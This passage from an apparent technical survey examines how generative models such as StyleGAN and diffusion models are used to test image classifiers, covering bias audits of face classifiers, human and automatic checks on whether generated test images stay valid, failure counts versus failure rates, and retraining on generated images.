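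Other recent work has moved away from StyleGAN. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives two reasons, based on an earlier attack that used StyleGAN2. The attack's copies of real photographs are imperfect, and each generator covers only one subject, such as faces. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) runs a gradient search on the latent vectors of a diffusion model's pretrained autoencoder, so it needs no new generator. However, *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that searches in diffusion models' latent spaces often fail to preserve what the original picture shows.

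### Audits of face classifiers

Researchers studying bias in face classifiers faced entangled features several years before Detect. One study tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found the most errors on dark-skinned women. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in those photographs, so either could have caused the errors. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues later used StyleGAN2 to vary the two separately in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020).

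The researchers generated 5,000 faces and had people rate each one for age, skin colour, hair length and other attributes. From the ratings, they calculated a direction in the latent space for each attribute. These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. To prevent this, they subtracted the overlap. For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the hair direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction from the hair direction leaves (0.64, −0.48). A step in this new direction changes hair length but not the predicted gender.

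Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these images too, and if they saw a man in a face generated to look female, it counted as male. The whole study needed 520,000 ratings, which cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours to collect. After removing fake-looking and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 images left.

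They tested two of their own gender classifiers, which made the most errors on dark-skinned women in photographs like those in the earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect after controlling for the other attributes. Hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all had an effect. In particular, the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. A developer who relied on the parliament photographs might add more dark-skinned women to the training data, but the results on generated faces support adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

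The finding about skin colour is not conclusive. When the program made a dark-skinned face look female, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The earrings may have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women as female, hiding a real effect of skin colour. The program also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, but people had rated facial hair, so the analysis could allow for it. The experiment did not include the commercial systems from the original study, so the result doesn't show that their errors had the same cause.

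Later audits applied the approach to other systems. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used generated faces and human ratings to test face recognition, and found the lowest error rates for White faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examined how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, associates faces with social judgements. Lighting affected these associations as much as age did, and facial expression affected them more. The demographic biases no longer showed in ordinary photographs, where lighting, expression and pose vary freely.

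More recent audits often use diffusion models, either alongside GANs or instead of them. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj and Fahad (2025) combine the two to create 10,000 faces for testing face recognition, and they attribute 42 percent of the remaining bias to lighting. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) uses faces from StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion to test whether five detectors of generated faces are biased by attributes such as face shape.

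*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) starts from real photographs and edits them with an instruction-following diffusion model. Human annotators filtered the results, and five others then checked whether the sensitive attribute had changed and whether the other attributes had stayed the same. Detect's published prompt has the vision-language model check only the glasses. Having it also check the other attributes would show when an edit meant to raise the eyebrows had also changed the person's age.

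## Whether the images stay realistic and keep their class

An altered image is only useful as a test if people can still tell what it shows. A search like Mimicry's doesn't check this, because it scores images by how much they confuse the classifier, and badly generated images confuse classifiers too.

A few malformed images can account for a large share of the failures a test finds. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 images, of which 100 are malformed. If the classifier mislabels half of the malformed images and 1 percent of the good ones, it makes 50 errors on malformed images and 99 on good ones. About a third of the failures come from the 1 percent of images that are malformed. A search can make this worse, because it keeps the images that most confuse the classifier and generates new ones from them.

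Kang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a search over raw pixels can end at static that a classifier confidently labels "cheetah". A generator rules out most such images, but only while the latent vector resembles those it received in training. Chen and colleagues note that even interpolating between two latent vectors can drift into invalid regions and produce artefacts.

Some flaws in the generated images are easy to see. Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, and mixing two classes can produce blended objects, such as a fish with feathers. Other images contain artefacts, such as blobs, torn edges or textures that belong to no object. Riccio and Tonella describe one of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures as an "incoherent patch of disparate elements".

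An object of a third class is harder to notice because the image may still look realistic. For instance, mixing a white shark and an electric ray might produce a convincing stingray, and the classifier would then be correct to label it "stingray".

### Limits on the search

One safeguard is to clamp every latent number to a fixed range, as in the benchmark of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. But clamping treats each number separately, so it can allow a vector that is very unusual as a whole. BigGAN's vectors have 128 numbers and a typical length of about 11.3. If the range is −3 to 3, clamping allows a vector whose numbers are all 3, although its length is about 34.

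Small steps help only if the search doesn't take too many of them, because the added noise builds up, as in GIFTbench's searches. Riccio and Tonella found the same weakness in tools that alter pixels. Some of these tools limit the size of each change, but many small changes can still ruin the image. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed instead.

Truncation makes a good starting image more likely, but it doesn't limit how far the search can move afterwards. Chen and colleagues set the truncation parameter ψ to 0.7 for faces and dogs and to 0.5 for cars.

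### What people saw in the images of five tools

Riccio and Tonella were the first to compare several kinds of test generator using both human and automatic judgements. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepJanus, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, which changes the output of a generator's first layers instead of its latent vector. All the seeds were images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and of pizza for ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not run on ImageNet.

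Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the digits, each person chose one of the ten classes or "no digit". For ImageNet, the choices were the seed's class, the class the classifier predicted, another real object or no real object. Two people assessed each image, and the researchers discarded images that only one of them considered valid.

In the table, the first figure is the percentage of the remaining images that people considered valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the seed's class.

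| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| DeepJanus | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | n/a |
| SINVAD | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |

Most of the house-number images SINVAD generated were valid, but few kept their label. The assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of those valid (about 90 percent). Only about six of the valid images (9 percent) still showed a 5. Most of the others looked like house numbers with a different digit, so the classifier may well have been right not to label them "5".

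For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced SINVAD's autoencoder with BigGAN. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 images and considered 6 of those valid. That is 60 percent, but with so few images the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Discarding the disputed images also makes the tool look better than it was, because both assessors accepted only 30 percent of all 20 images. Of the 6 they accepted, 5 still showed a pizza.

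Feature Perturbations used BigGAN as well, but people recognised a pizza in all 20 of its images. Riccio and Tonella suggest that it did better than SINVAD because it keeps the values inside the generator within the range observed during training, whereas SINVAD had no such limit. The benefit was less clear on house numbers, where Feature Perturbations preserved the label much more often than SINVAD, but fewer of its images were valid.

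On SVHN, half of DLFuzz's valid images no longer counted as a 5, which is odd because DLFuzz only adds slight noise to a photograph and should hardly ever turn a 5 into another digit. The unaltered photographs may already have been hard to read, because they are small and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. The study reports no ratings of unaltered photographs, so readers cannot tell how many labels the tools changed.

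### Why automatic validators missed the bad images

Checking images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both rebuild the image with a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier, then measure the difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error. The autoencoder should rebuild images similar to its training images well and others badly, so a large error suggests that the image is invalid.

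The two tools set the limit on this error differently. DAIV uses the value that best separates the training images from a second, unrelated collection, such as images of clothing for a digit classifier. (DAIV's measure also accounts for the autoencoder's uncertainty about each pixel.) SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and lets the tester choose a false-alarm rate. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 percent, so about one ordinary image in 10,000 would fail.

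On average, the validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time. A program that accepted every image would have scored about 88 percent, averaged the same way, because people considered most of the images valid. On ImageNet, both validators did accept every image, so their 87 percent accuracy there is the average share of images that people considered valid.

The validators did even worse on images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the two tools that use generative models. Across the three datasets, both assessors rejected 26 of these images, and neither validator rejected any of them. SelfOracle accepted every image from the two tools, and DAIV rejected 11 that both assessors had considered valid.

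A likely reason is that the generator and the autoencoder are trained on similar images. A malformed pizza may consist of ordinary patches of cheese, plate and tablecloth, which the autoencoder can rebuild easily. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost anything.

The validators also rejected unusual images that people could read easily. DeepXplore often made the black background of MNIST digits slightly grey, and DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted. DeepJanus produced house numbers in pure black and white, unlike any photograph in the collection, and the validators rejected all 46 that people accepted.

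Neither validator checks whether an image keeps its label. A perfect 1 made from a 5 has a low reconstruction error because it is a normal digit.

### How people rated Mimicry's images

Weißl and colleagues asked people to rate ten images from each tool for each dataset. They recruited 30 people per dataset and kept the answers of about 20 after removing those who failed an attention check. The raters first saw examples of the real images.

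The table shows the average share of ratings in which people recognised any class, and the combined share for the two intended classes, source and target. The fourth column gives the difference between the two for Mimicry.

| Dataset | Mimicry, any class | Mimicry, source or target | Mimicry, difference | SINVAD, any class | SINVAD, source or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.882 | 0.083 | 0.790 | 0.628 |
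| FashionMNIST | 0.944 | 0.697 | 0.247 | 0.757 | 0.481 |
| SVHN | 0.865 | 0.565 | 0.300 | 0.673 | 0.366 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.559 | 0.244 | 0.589 | 0.375 |
| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.252 | 0.459 | 0.707 | 0.307 |

For MNIST, people named a class in nearly all the ratings, usually one of the two that Mimicry had mixed. For ImageNet, they named a class in 71 percent of ratings, but it was an intended one in only about 25 percent. They named some other class in about 46 percent and recognised no class in the remaining 29 percent.

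These shares are approximate because raters could tick several classes, and the paper does not explain exactly how multiple ticks were scored. Someone who ticked both the source and the target may count twice in the 25 percent, in which case even fewer ratings named an intended class.

Raters can give a wrong answer even when the image is good. The ten ImageNet classes include three sharks and two rays, and many people can't tell a tiger shark from a great white. The study used real images only to introduce the classes and to check raters' attention. Having raters assess real photographs in the same way as the generated images would have shown how often they confuse these animals anyway.

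The validity figure of 0.711 is also generous, because a rater who guesses "stingray" for a vague grey shape counts as much as one who is certain.

On ImageNet, people recognised an intended class slightly more often in SINVAD's images than in Mimicry's. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs an existing photograph, and a blurred hen still looks like a hen at 128 by 128 pixels, while Mimicry mixes features of two classes and can produce an animal that nobody has seen before. This explanation is plausible, but the gap of 0.055 is small for ten images per tool. Replacing one Mimicry image that nobody recognised with one that nearly everyone did would reverse it. Using about 20 raters makes each image's score more reliable, but it doesn't make ten images representative of the hundred that each tool produced.

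### Similarity scores, FID and confidence

The common automatic measures test realism even less directly than reconstruction error does. Each can accept a bad image and reject a good one.

| Measure | What it compares | A bad image that can pass | A good image that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | An image and its rebuilt copy | A patchwork of familiar textures | A clear digit on a grey background |
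| SSIM or L2 distance to the seed | Pixels or small patches | A near-copy of a malformed seed | The same car moved to one side |
| LPIPS distance to the seed | Features inside a network | A near-copy of a malformed seed | A good picture of a different car |
| Classifier's confidence | Support for each class | Static labelled "cheetah" | A clear picture that the classifier gets wrong |

SSIM, L2 and LPIPS measure how far an image has moved from its seed, so they can't show whether the seed was good. Even when the seed is good, an image close to it may not keep its label. In the truncation study, the mixed images had to meet a strict SSIM limit, yet people rejected more than half of the untruncated MNIST digits. Testers can use these measures to limit how much an image changes, but people still have to judge the result.

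Chen and colleagues use two similarity measures for this purpose because each makes up for a weakness in the other. MS-SSIM responds mainly to structure and less to colour, so they add an L2 distance to detect colour shifts. Neither measures whether the new colour looks natural.

The table omits FID because it measures whole sets of images, so it can't show whether any single image is realistic. Testers usually calculate it from random samples of the generator's output, so a good score is little evidence of quality in a search that deliberately picks out unusual images. For ImageNet, Mimicry used StyleGAN-XL, which has an excellent FID, but people rarely recognised the intended classes.

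Calculating FID on the search results wouldn't solve the problem. The sets are usually too small for a reliable score, and even excellent boundary images should differ from ordinary photographs, which would worsen the score. Similarly, a set of flawless 5s would get a poor FID against all of MNIST because it contains no other digits.

The classifier's own confidence is the least suitable of these measures. A boundary search looks for images where the classifier is almost equally confident in two classes, so a successful result gets an uncertain prediction whether it shows an ambiguous digit or a smudge. Keeping only high-confidence images would discard the ones the search was meant to find and keep the static that the classifier labels a cheetah.

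### Validators that learn from people

A validator can also be a network trained on human judgements. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers to separate valid images from invalid ones, using the images and labels from Riccio and Tonella's study.

Because the study contained few invalid images, the program made more by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the existing ones. It kept a new version only if the classifier under test still mislabelled it, so that the training set resembled the images a tester would want to check.

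DeepNaqqal agreed with people more often than six other validators did on all three datasets, and its accuracy was up to 14 percent higher than the strongest competitor's. The competitors included methods based on reconstruction error, methods that measure distance from the training images in a network's features, and vision-language models. DeepNaqqal also worked well on images from tools whose images were not in its training data.

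That makes it a better first filter than reconstruction error, but it predicts only validity. Most of SINVAD's 67 valid house numbers showed the wrong digit, and even a perfect validity checker would accept them all. The filter's training labels also come from images that started as a 5 or a pizza, so a tester should check it again before using it on other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

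Another way to reduce the work is active learning, in which the program chooses which images a person should label next. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) applies this to test images in order to balance accuracy against manual effort.

### Vision-language models as judges

Detect uses a vision-language model to judge whether a changed feature matters and to relabel boundary images. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with people on both tasks. Sixty-nine people answered 1,069 questions. The researchers discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks.

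For relabelling, every model except Mistral's smallest came close to the highest level of agreement that people reached with each other. Judging whether a feature matters was harder. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was among the best at this, and Chen and colleagues chose it for Detect because it was also cheap and fast.

These results support using such models to check labels for simple attributes, such as whether a person is wearing glasses. They give less support for using the models to judge realism, because neither job involves deciding whether a face looks real.

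In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) tested vision-language models instead of ordinary classifiers. They changed images, texts or both, and looked for wrong answers to questions such as what colour some doughnuts are. Their tool edits images with VQGAN instead of StyleGAN. VQGAN represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list, and the tool replaces some of the most common codes.

VLTest first filters the altered images with CLIP, a model that turns an image into a vector describing its content. It discards an altered image if its vector's similarity to the seed's is below 0.90. In a test on 3,000 altered images, 86.5 percent still had the same correct answer before filtering. The filter kept 91.2 percent of these, and 95.4 percent of all the images it kept had the same correct answer.

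For every 1,000 altered images, this works out as follows:

| | Answer preserved | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 789 | 38 |
| Discarded by the filter | 76 | 97 |

The filter removes about 72 percent of the images with a changed answer and about 9 percent of the good ones. However, another model, rather than people, judged the images in this test. The 0.90 limit suits VLTest's edits but may be wrong for StyleGAN mixtures, which are supposed to move towards another class.

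That other model, Llama-4-Maverick, acts as the judge. It receives the original image and text, the correct answer and the altered version, and classifies the altered version as preserving the answer, changing it or being invalid. It can also abstain. At this stage it doesn't receive the tested model's answer, so that answer can't influence the classification. In a separate step, it judges whether the tested model's answer is wrong.

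Duan and colleagues checked the judge by having nine graduate students label a sample of its decisions. Two students labelled each case independently, without seeing the judge's decision, and a third resolved disagreements. For VLTest's default settings, the students confirmed 88.8 to 94.6 percent of the reported failures, depending on the task and the type of failure. They also agreed with 85 to 95 percent of the sampled rejections.

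For image changes alone, the judge confirmed 86 to 92 percent of the apparent failures. Counting all of them would therefore have overstated the total by 9 to 16 percent. The overstatement would probably be much larger for Mimicry, which deliberately mixes in another class.

Duan and colleagues also measured the effect of passing an image through VQGAN without any edit, which LATTE's evaluation did not. This changed the correct answer for 2 to 6 percent of the seeds, which they then excluded. It changed the tested model's output for 4 to 9 percent of the remaining seeds. A tester who starts from real photographs should compare each altered image with both the original and the generator's unedited copy.

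A vision-language model can therefore do much of the sorting, but its mistakes may be systematic. The judge in VLTest is given the original answer, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it too ready to conclude that nothing has changed. A judge may also share weaknesses with the classifier if both use the same image encoder. VLTest reduces this risk by using a judge and filters from different model families than the models under test. In the DeepNaqqal study, a network trained on human labels agreed with people more often than the vision-language judges did. The models discussed there, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

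### A procedure for checking the images

The following procedure combines the best features of these studies and avoids most of their gaps.

1. Draw a random sample from all the images that changed the classifier's answer. Choosing the best-looking ones would hide the problem. With 100 images, an estimate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With ten images, it is about 31.

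2. Add real images from the test set and ordinary images from the generator, with the same classes in similar proportions. If people can't name the real images, the classes are too hard or the pictures too small. If they can name the real images but not the ordinary generated ones, the generator is at fault. If they have trouble only with the images from the search, the search has probably gone too far.

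3. Shuffle all the images and hide where they came from, the seed's class and the classifier's answer. Kang and colleagues gave each participant 30 altered images and 3 real ones in this way. Some of the real digits turned out to be among the most confusing, which the researchers could only discover because they had included them.

4. Ask people what each image shows. Offer the task's classes, an option for two equally plausible classes and a "none of these" option. If there are hundreds of classes, list the source, the target and several similar classes, and add "another object". Without the extra choices, people have to assign a class to pictures that show nothing recognisable.

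5. Ask separately whether the image could be a real photograph or a real handwritten digit. A purple dog should count as a dog in the previous question even if everyone answers "no" here.

6. Have at least two people judge each image independently, and ask a third when they disagree. Include a few easy images to detect careless answers. For medical scans or dog breeds, the raters need to know the subject.

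7. Report validity, label preservation and realism separately, each as a share of all the images in the sample, and list the disputed images too. For SINVAD's house numbers, the result would be 67 valid images, 7 invalid and 26 disputed out of 100, with about 6 valid images that still showed a 5. The published figure of 90 percent leaves out the disputed images.

8. Test any automatic filter on this labelled sample before using it on the rest. Count the bad images it removes and the good ones it loses, because overall accuracy can look high even if the filter accepts everything.

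Human rating is manageable for simple images. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people took about 7 seconds to assess an altered digit, so three people could each rate 300 such images in about 35 minutes. Complex photographs and specialist subjects will take longer.

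## What a failing image shows about the classifier

If a search starts from a handwritten 5 and ends with an image that the classifier labels "6", the result has four possible explanations. The tester needs people's answers to tell them apart.

| What people see | Explanation | Is "6" a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear 5 | The classifier is wrong | Yes |
| A clear 6 | The image changed class | No |
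| A digit that could be a 5 or a 6 | The image is ambiguous | No |
| No recognisable digit | The image is malformed | No, because there is no right answer |

A classifier can still be wrong about an image that has changed class. If people see a clear 8, for example, the answer "6" is wrong. Counts of label-preserving failures, such as those of Maryam and colleagues, leave out these errors and slightly understate the number of faults. A tester can include them by comparing the classifier's answer with what people see instead of with the seed's label. Some answers are wrong even when the image is ambiguous, such as "8" for a digit that could only be a 5 or a 6.

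A malformed image can still reveal a fault in another part of the product. Some products include a supervisor, a program that should stop the classifier from acting on images it can't handle. The supervisor has failed if it lets a meaningless smudge through.

### Ambiguous images

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct. These are the probabilities an ideal expert would assign, so ambiguity depends on the task and not on the classifier. Each classifier has its own decision boundary, and an image on that boundary may be ambiguous, malformed or clear.

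A classifier's uncertainty about an image is weak evidence that the image is ambiguous. Weiss and his co-authors ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and took the 300 with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the confidences are spread over the classes. They judged only 18 of the 300 to be possibly ambiguous. The others included malformed digits and clear digits that the classifier should have recognised easily. A search that mixes two classes will probably produce a larger share of ambiguous images than these ordinary test images contained.

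Ambiguity also affects where the boundary should be. If people only disagree about images on a path from a 5 to a 6 when the mixing weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, a good classifier should change its answer within that range. A classifier that changes at 0.38 mislabels some clear 5s. Weiss and colleagues add that training on such clear errors should improve the classifier, while training on ambiguous images may not.

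AmbiGuess generates ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. It trains an autoencoder on only two classes, arranges their latent vectors in two separate clusters and generates images from the gap between them. Another network estimates the probability of each class. The test set includes only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, such as 0.60 and 0.40.

Classifiers trained only on ordinary MNIST images ranked the two intended classes first and second for 32 percent of the ambiguous digits. After training on ambiguous digits as well, they did so for 95 percent, and their accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, going from 97.4 to 97.0 percent. An ordinary classifier may therefore be uncertain about an ambiguous image but rank the wrong classes highest. The method suits digits better than clothing, because many of the clothing images look like one item laid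 over another, which a camera would probably never record.

Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 supervisors, and the table shows three of them. Each score is the probability that the supervisor rates a randomly chosen ambiguous or invalid image as more unusual than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MDSA measures how far the classifier's internal values are from those for training images of the predicted class.

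| Supervisor | MNIST, ambiguous | MNIST, invalid | Fashion MNIST, ambiguous | Fashion MNIST, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the confidences | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

High entropy with a low MDSA value therefore suggests an ambiguous image, and a high MDSA value suggests an invalid one. This could help a tester sort a large batch before people look at it, but the experiment was easier than the real task. The classifiers had trained on ambiguous images, and the invalid images were clothes shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothing classifier, which are much easier to detect than a smudge made of pen strokes.

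People's answers can also mislead if only a few people are asked. When an image looks equally like a 5 and a 6, two people will agree half the time. The chance that ten people all agree is 1 in 512.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the share of images of some defined kind that the classifier gets wrong. A search looks for failures rather than sampling images of any such kind, and the number it finds depends heavily on how far it goes and how long it runs.

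Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, measured this effect on a German traffic-sign classifier. They generated signs with a conditional variational autoencoder, which receives the class separately from the latent vector. Their search followed the classifier's gradient towards a wrong answer, but could change each latent number only up to a set limit. For each setting, they generated 8,600 images and calculated the percentage that the classifier mislabelled:

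| Limit on the change | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 97% |

The classifier was the same throughout, and it mislabelled about 11 percent of real test images. Even without a search, its error rate on generated images depended on where the latent vectors came from. It made no errors on images from the centre of the latent space, but it mislabelled 33 percent when the latent numbers ranged from −2 to 2.

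Maryam and colleagues found a similar effect with a GAN on MNIST. When they increased the starting step size tenfold, the number of misclassified images from the same 99 usable seeds rose from 8 to 96.

Comparing two classifiers with the same seeds and budget reduces this problem, but the raw counts can still be misleading. The following numbers are invented.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
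| Seeds | 100 | 100 |
| Flips | 60 | 40 |
| Share of flips that are valid and preserve the label | 25% | 50% |
| Valid, label-preserving failures | 15 | 20 |

B has more confirmed faults than A, although A flips more often. Some of A's other 45 flips may be correct, because a good classifier should change its answer when a 5 becomes a 6. A broken classifier that answers "5" to everything would never flip on a seed showing a 5. With only 100 seeds, the difference between A's 15 confirmed faults and B's 20 could easily be due to chance, and neither number means that the classifier fails on that percentage of handwritten digits.

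To estimate an error rate, the tester has to draw images at random instead of searching for failures, then count the errors. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues did this with BigGAN in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021). They trained the GAN on the same images as the classifiers, generated a random labelled set, and used each classifier's accuracy on that set to predict its accuracy on real test images. The predictions accounted for 80 percent of the variation between classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 92 percent on Tiny ImageNet (R² of 0.804 and 0.918). Accuracy on the generated images ranked pairs of classifiers correctly about nine times out of ten.

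This is good evidence that a GAN can be useful for measuring average accuracy, even if it doesn't reproduce all the variety in the data. It is much weaker evidence about rare images, which hardly affect an average.

Sampling can also measure the failure rate under a particular condition. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generated photographs of flies with a text-to-image model and collected those that an ImageNet classifier mislabelled. They then used a captioning model's descriptions of these failures as new prompts. The classifier labelled 0.72 percent of the images "bee" when the prompt described a fly on a flower, compared with 0.0014 percent for flies in general. They sampled until they had 20 such errors, which takes about 2,800 images at the higher rate and 1.4 million at the lower one.

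A tester with StyleGAN could do something similar by setting one style value, generating many random images and comparing the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on unaltered images. This would still give an error rate for generated images, and the real rate would also depend on how often the condition occurs in use.

### What the generator cannot reveal

A search that finds no failures has covered only images its generator can produce. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a fault if the relevant feature is missing from the training data or the latent space.

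A generator's images can each be convincing examples of their class and still lack variety as a set. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) reports that independent classifiers' predictions matched the labels of GAN images about as often as those of real test images. But networks trained on the GAN images overfitted and did worse on real ones.

The generator may also share the classifier's mistakes if both learned from the same images. For example, if those images included 7s mislabelled "1", the generator may produce a 7 when the tester requests a 1. The classifier then labels it "1", and the test records no error.

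*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives an extreme example of how test images can hide a classifier's faults when they come from the same source as its training images. A ResNet-50 trained only on images from the text-to-image model Flux-dev scored 95.5 percent on new images from that model but 19.3 percent on real photographs. The same network trained on ImageNet photographs scored 73.0 percent on the real photographs. The gap between scores on generated and real images should be much smaller for a classifier trained on real photographs, as in most of the StyleGAN studies.

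*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained to label generated images correctly and real ones incorrectly. Neural networks can easily tell the two apart, even when people can't, so a classifier can fail on real images in a way that no test on generated images would reveal. Such a classifier is unlikely to arise by accident. With ordinary training, the paper found that higher error on generated images did at least indicate higher error on real ones.

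A partial remedy is to use a generator trained on more images than the classifier. Chen and colleagues started with StyleGAN2 models trained on large collections of faces, dogs and cars, then fine-tuned each on a few thousand images for the task. They argue that a generator trained only on the classifier's data usually learns a narrower range of features.

Gaps in coverage are hardest to check for the rarest images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses generated images because labelled real examples of rare subgroups are usually unavailable. But without real examples, a tester can't verify that the generator renders the subgroup accurately.

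### Recovering planted faults

Researchers can test a method by giving a classifier a known fault and checking whether the method finds it. Speth and colleagues did this with traffic signs by mislabelling training images that were bright around the edges. Images with brighter edges were more likely to get a wrong label. When about 10 percent of the training images met the brightness condition, the retrained classifier's accuracy on real test images fell from 89.1 to 80.8 percent.

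The researchers then generated difficult images of the "No Passing" sign and grouped them by their latent vectors, which had 16 numbers. For comparison, they calculated the average latent vector of randomly drawn signs with bright edges. They defined a group's distance from this average as the largest difference in any of the 16 numbers.

The original classifier's failures formed three groups, all more than 1.09 from the bright-edge average. The faulty classifier's failures included a group of 385 images only 0.41 from that average, and the image at the centre of this group had bright surroundings. In a similar experiment on MNIST, Speth and colleagues mislabelled digits with thick strokes, and the groups were even easier to separate.

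This shows that the method can recover a fault, but the conditions were favourable. Speth and colleagues chose brightness and stroke thickness partly because the autoencoder already represented them. The search also contributed little in one comparison, where the classifier had a more common version of the brightness fault. About 1,000 of 2,000 randomly drawn signs matched the fault pattern, and the search raised this to about 1,200. With rarer faults, the results looked more like those of the original classifier.

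In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) planted faults in face classifiers and looked for them with StyleGAN2-ADA. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and only 100 of each other combination. About 99 percent of the young people had a fringe, so the classifier could predict age in most of the training photographs from the fringe alone.

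The tool ZOOM lets the tester list features in words. It uses CLIP to turn each phrase into a direction in StyleGAN's style space S, then searches along that direction for the largest change in the classifier's output. In each of the biased classifiers shown, the planted feature had the strongest effect when averaged over many faces. However, these biases were very strong, and ZOOM can't identify a feature, such as a fringe, unless the tester thinks to list it.

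### Retraining on generated images

Testers often retrain the classifier on the images it got wrong, both to improve it and to show that the images were useful. Chen and colleagues retrained their glasses classifier on a mix of 80 percent original training photographs and 20 percent images from Detect. They updated only the last layer and set aside a fifth of the generated images for testing.

After retraining, accuracy on the generated boundary images rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on real test photographs stayed at 0.997. Retraining therefore did no measurable harm on real photographs, but there is no evidence that it helped. The classifier already made only 3 errors per 1,000 photographs, so it had little room to improve, and the test set may contain few of the unusual faces on which retraining could make a difference.

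The perfect score on generated images is not strong evidence either. The same generator produced the new training images and the test images, and the same vision-language model labelled both. The classifier may have learned how that model labels half-vanished glasses, which may differ from how people would label them. Before retraining, the classifier's predictions already matched 93.5 percent of the labels, so it was not misclassifying most of these boundary images.

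Luo and colleagues retrained two classifiers that had more room for improvement on real photographs. They used a mixture of CelebA photographs and images from ZOOM, then measured flip resistance, the share of images on which a new search failed to change the classifier's answer within 25 steps.

| Classifier | Flip resistance before | Flip resistance after | Real accuracy before | Real accuracy after |
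|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 19.54% | 97.36% | 86.10% | 86.29% |
| Big lips | 14.12% | 99.19% | 74.36% | 75.39% |

After retraining, the classifiers' predictions were far harder to flip, but their accuracy on real photographs rose by at most about 1 percentage point. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues labelled each altered image with the classifier's prediction for the unaltered one. If the classifier had mistaken an older face for a young one, retraining made it repeat the mistake more consistently.

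Retraining on generated images can help more when the images add new situations and have reliable labels. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) tested a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, such as "car" or "building". A simulator produced each scene with its correct labels, and a GAN turned the label map into a realistic street photograph. Retraining on the failures raised the network's accuracy on real images by eight percentage points. Much of the gain probably came from the simulator, which supplied new arrangements of roads and cars that the GAN could not have produced by mixing existing photographs. The labels could still be wrong where the GAN's image did not match the label map.

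### Checking a failure on real photographs

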